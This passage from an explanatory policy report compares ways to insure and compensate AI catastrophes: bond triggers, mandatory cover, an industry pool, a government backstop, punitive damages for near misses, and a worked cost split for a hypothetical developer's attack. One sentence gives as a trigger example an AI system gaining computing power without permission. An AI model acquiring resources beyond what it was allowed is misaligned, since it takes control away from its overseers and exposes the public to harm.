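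The trigger, the condition under which investors must pay, is harder to design than the price is to set. If investors pay only after a court awards damages, victims could wait years. A measurable trigger, such as an AI system gaining access to a certain amount of computing power without permission, would get money to victims sooner, but the disaster that happens might not meet it. A trigger based on the whole industry's losses would avoid arguments over which developer was responsible but weaken each developer's reason to be careful.

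An AI catastrophe would probably cause AI shares to fall, so investors could lose money on their bonds and shares at the same time. Hurricane bonds have much less of this problem. Reti and Weil suggest that some investors would bet against technology shares to protect themselves.

They also argue that a lack of buyers for the bonds at a plausible price would suggest that the risk is higher than developers or regulators assume. But investors could also stay away because they don't understand the trigger or don't trust the index. Reti runs Exona Lab, a start-up that measures AI risk, and could benefit from a market that needs such measurements.

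### Trout's narrow mandate

Trout wants governments to require only the few frontier developers to carry insurance, and only for named catastrophes. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover, and the insurer could not exclude attacks on critical infrastructure or harm from biological and other weapons of mass destruction. He contrasts this with a broad requirement for perhaps $100 million of cover, which insurers could meet with policies that mostly pay for routine accidents.

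He would also ban pure captives, which are insurance companies that cover only their own parent. If Brant used one, it would be promising to pay itself, and no outsider would have to examine the risk. Large developers could easily set up captives, while smaller ones might not find an insurer.

Trout doubts that the market would supply $2 billion by itself. He wants governments to encourage developers to form a mutual, and to threaten them with a more expensive compulsory pool if they don't. The threat is plausible because developers would benefit directly from a mutual's lower premiums.

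The requirement would add little compensation for a company as rich as Brant. Brant can already pay $20 billion, so another $2 billion would help victims only in the very worst attacks. The better argument for the policy is that someone outside Brant would have $2 billion at stake and a reason to inspect the company. The added compensation would matter much more for a frontier developer with few assets. Trout's employer, AIUC, could gain from any rule that increases demand for AI insurance.

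### Layered proposals for a government backstop

The AIUC-led report combines several of these arrangements in a tower. Private insurers would pay first, followed by an industry mutual and catastrophe bonds, with the government taking the largest losses. Trout and colleagues think private markets could absorb catastrophe losses up to the low tens of billions of dollars, and they would leave losses above $50 billion mostly to governments. They describe the tower's proportions as illustrative, so its layers are not estimates of what a catastrophe would cost.

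Governments arguably already back losses beyond private insurance implicitly, because no government could credibly refuse help after a national disaster. A government that promises this help in advance can ask for something in return, such as security measures, disclosure or a yearly payment. It could also give insurers summary results from classified tests of AI models, which no private evaluator could produce.

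CSIS similarly recommends that federal money sit above the industry's own money, not replace it. It repeats rough figures from the AIUC-led report, about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions, but considers the order of the layers more important than the amounts. It wants Congress to prepare the backstop but introduce it in stages. The government would first collect incident data and map which losses insurers exclude before setting the amounts. Congress would also have to define which model failures count, how large the losses must be and who certifies them. Unclear wording can be expensive, as shown by the dispute over Merck's $1.4 billion NotPetya claim.

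The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey doubt that a backstop is necessary. They argue that existing policies already pay some AI claims and that a dedicated market will develop, as it did for cyber insurance. CSIS replies that if they are right, the backstop would never pay out and would cost nothing. But CSIS overlooks the effect of free protection on behavior. A developer that expected the government to pay for the worst outcomes might take more risk, and taxpayers would have given away valuable cover even if the backstop never paid out.

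The two proposals are connected, and many of their backers have an interest in the outcome. Staff of the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, and the developers Anthropic and OpenAI helped write the AIUC-led report, which states that authorship does not mean agreement with every claim. Insurers and brokers would gain business, and developers would gain protection. The nonprofit Fathom, which also has an author on that report, funded the CSIS paper and developed the idea of licensed verifiers that CSIS recommends.

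### Making developers pay for near misses

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who co-wrote the bond proposal, also proposes that courts award larger punitive damages when an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. The developer would then pay for the catastrophic risk while it still had the money, since nobody could pay for the catastrophe itself.

In the Brant example, the harm beyond Brant's $20 billion averages $40 million a year. Suppose one near miss every ten years leads to a successful lawsuit. For Brant to bear the full expected cost, the damages would have to be:

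Punitive damages per case = $40 million a year / 0.1 cases a year = $400 million

If Brant expected to pay less whenever it reduced the risk, it would have a reason to count the $80 billion it now ignores. Unlike a backstop, this approach does not require taxpayers to promise anything.

However, courts would need to estimate how likely the catastrophe was, and the public accounts of the 2026 incidents show how hard that is. If the same ten-year period produced two successful lawsuits, the right amount per case would be half as large. Developers would also have more reason to hide near misses, which insurers and regulators need to hear about. Some scholars instead want to limit or ban punitive damages in these cases, because unpredictable awards make a risk harder to insure.

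### The lesson from cyber insurance

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff use the record of cyber insurance to question whether insurers can make AI safer. By Trout's account, they argue that insurers will find it very hard to tell which developers are riskier, so they will base premiums on easily checked facts, such as a company's size and industry, and may exclude much of the risk from coverage.

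CSIS notes that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a reliable way to verify customers' security. After an attack, companies and their insurers sometimes let lawyers keep the investigation's findings private to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This secrecy prevents others from learning how the attack worked.

Trout replies that insurers can require precautions even when they can't price them, as cyber insurers do with a second login step. Crude premiums might help too, because a developer that pays more as it grows has a reason to expand more slowly. He also points out that government agencies would have trouble measuring the same risks.

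These replies show that insurance could have some effect, but not that it would lead a developer to choose the right safeguards. Crane's own premium falls by less than 6% if Brant halves the chance of an attack. Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to make companies report standardized incident data, and their critics, CSIS and the AIUC-led report, also call for compulsory reporting of severe incidents.

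None of these arrangements can compensate for human extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive the money. Trout and colleagues accept this, but think that insuring smaller catastrophes could help prevent extinction. That could work where both have the same cause. If Crane made Brant test its emergency shutdown, for example, the shutdown might also stop a far more dangerous model. But an insurer that can lose at most $2 billion has no financial reason to pay for a safeguard that matters only in worse disasters. Governments have to deal with that part of the risk in advance, through regulation and spending on safety.

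### Who would pay for the Brant attack

Suppose a new law made Brant liable for all the harm from an attack and divided the cost into four layers. The pool would consist of five developers, including Brant, each paying an equal share after the attack:

| Who pays | $1 billion attack | $10 billion attack | $100 billion attack | Average cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crane, the first $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $5 million |
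| Brant, the next $4.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $4.5 billion | $4.5 billion | $17 million |
| The developers' pool, the next $15 billion | $0 | $5 billion | $15 billion | $20 million |
| The government, the next $80 billion | $0 | $0 | $80 billion | $40 million |

The last column uses Crane's central estimates and adds up to the $82 million given earlier. The top layer suits a government because a government can borrow the money after an attack. A private insurer that had to set aside $80 billion in advance, at an 8% cost of capital, would need $6.4 billion a year, 160 times the layer's expected annual loss.

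The design would compensate every victim but weaken Brant's reason to prevent the attack. Brant could lose at most $7.5 billion of its own money, including its $3 billion share of the pool, and would survive even the worst version of the attack. The $30 million safeguard, which halves the chance of an attack, would save Brant only $13 million a year, down from $21 million without the new law.

The government could correct this by charging Brant for the top layer. If the charge equaled the expected cost, it would fall from $40 million a year to $20 million once Brant added the safeguard. Brant would then save $33 million in total, enough to make the safeguard worth buying. But the right charge could be anywhere from $4 million to $200 million a year across Crane's range for the chance of an attack. The government would also need evidence that the safeguard halved the risk, or Brant could get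 the discount for a measure that did nothing.

The pool is the layer most likely to fail. Price-Anderson divides its second layer among 95 reactors at $158 million each, while this pool would need $3 billion from each of five developers. After a $100 billion attack, customers might abandon all five, and Brant's four rivals would have to pay a total of $12 billion as their income fell. If they couldn't, the government would have to either pay their share or leave that part of the victims' losses uncompensated.
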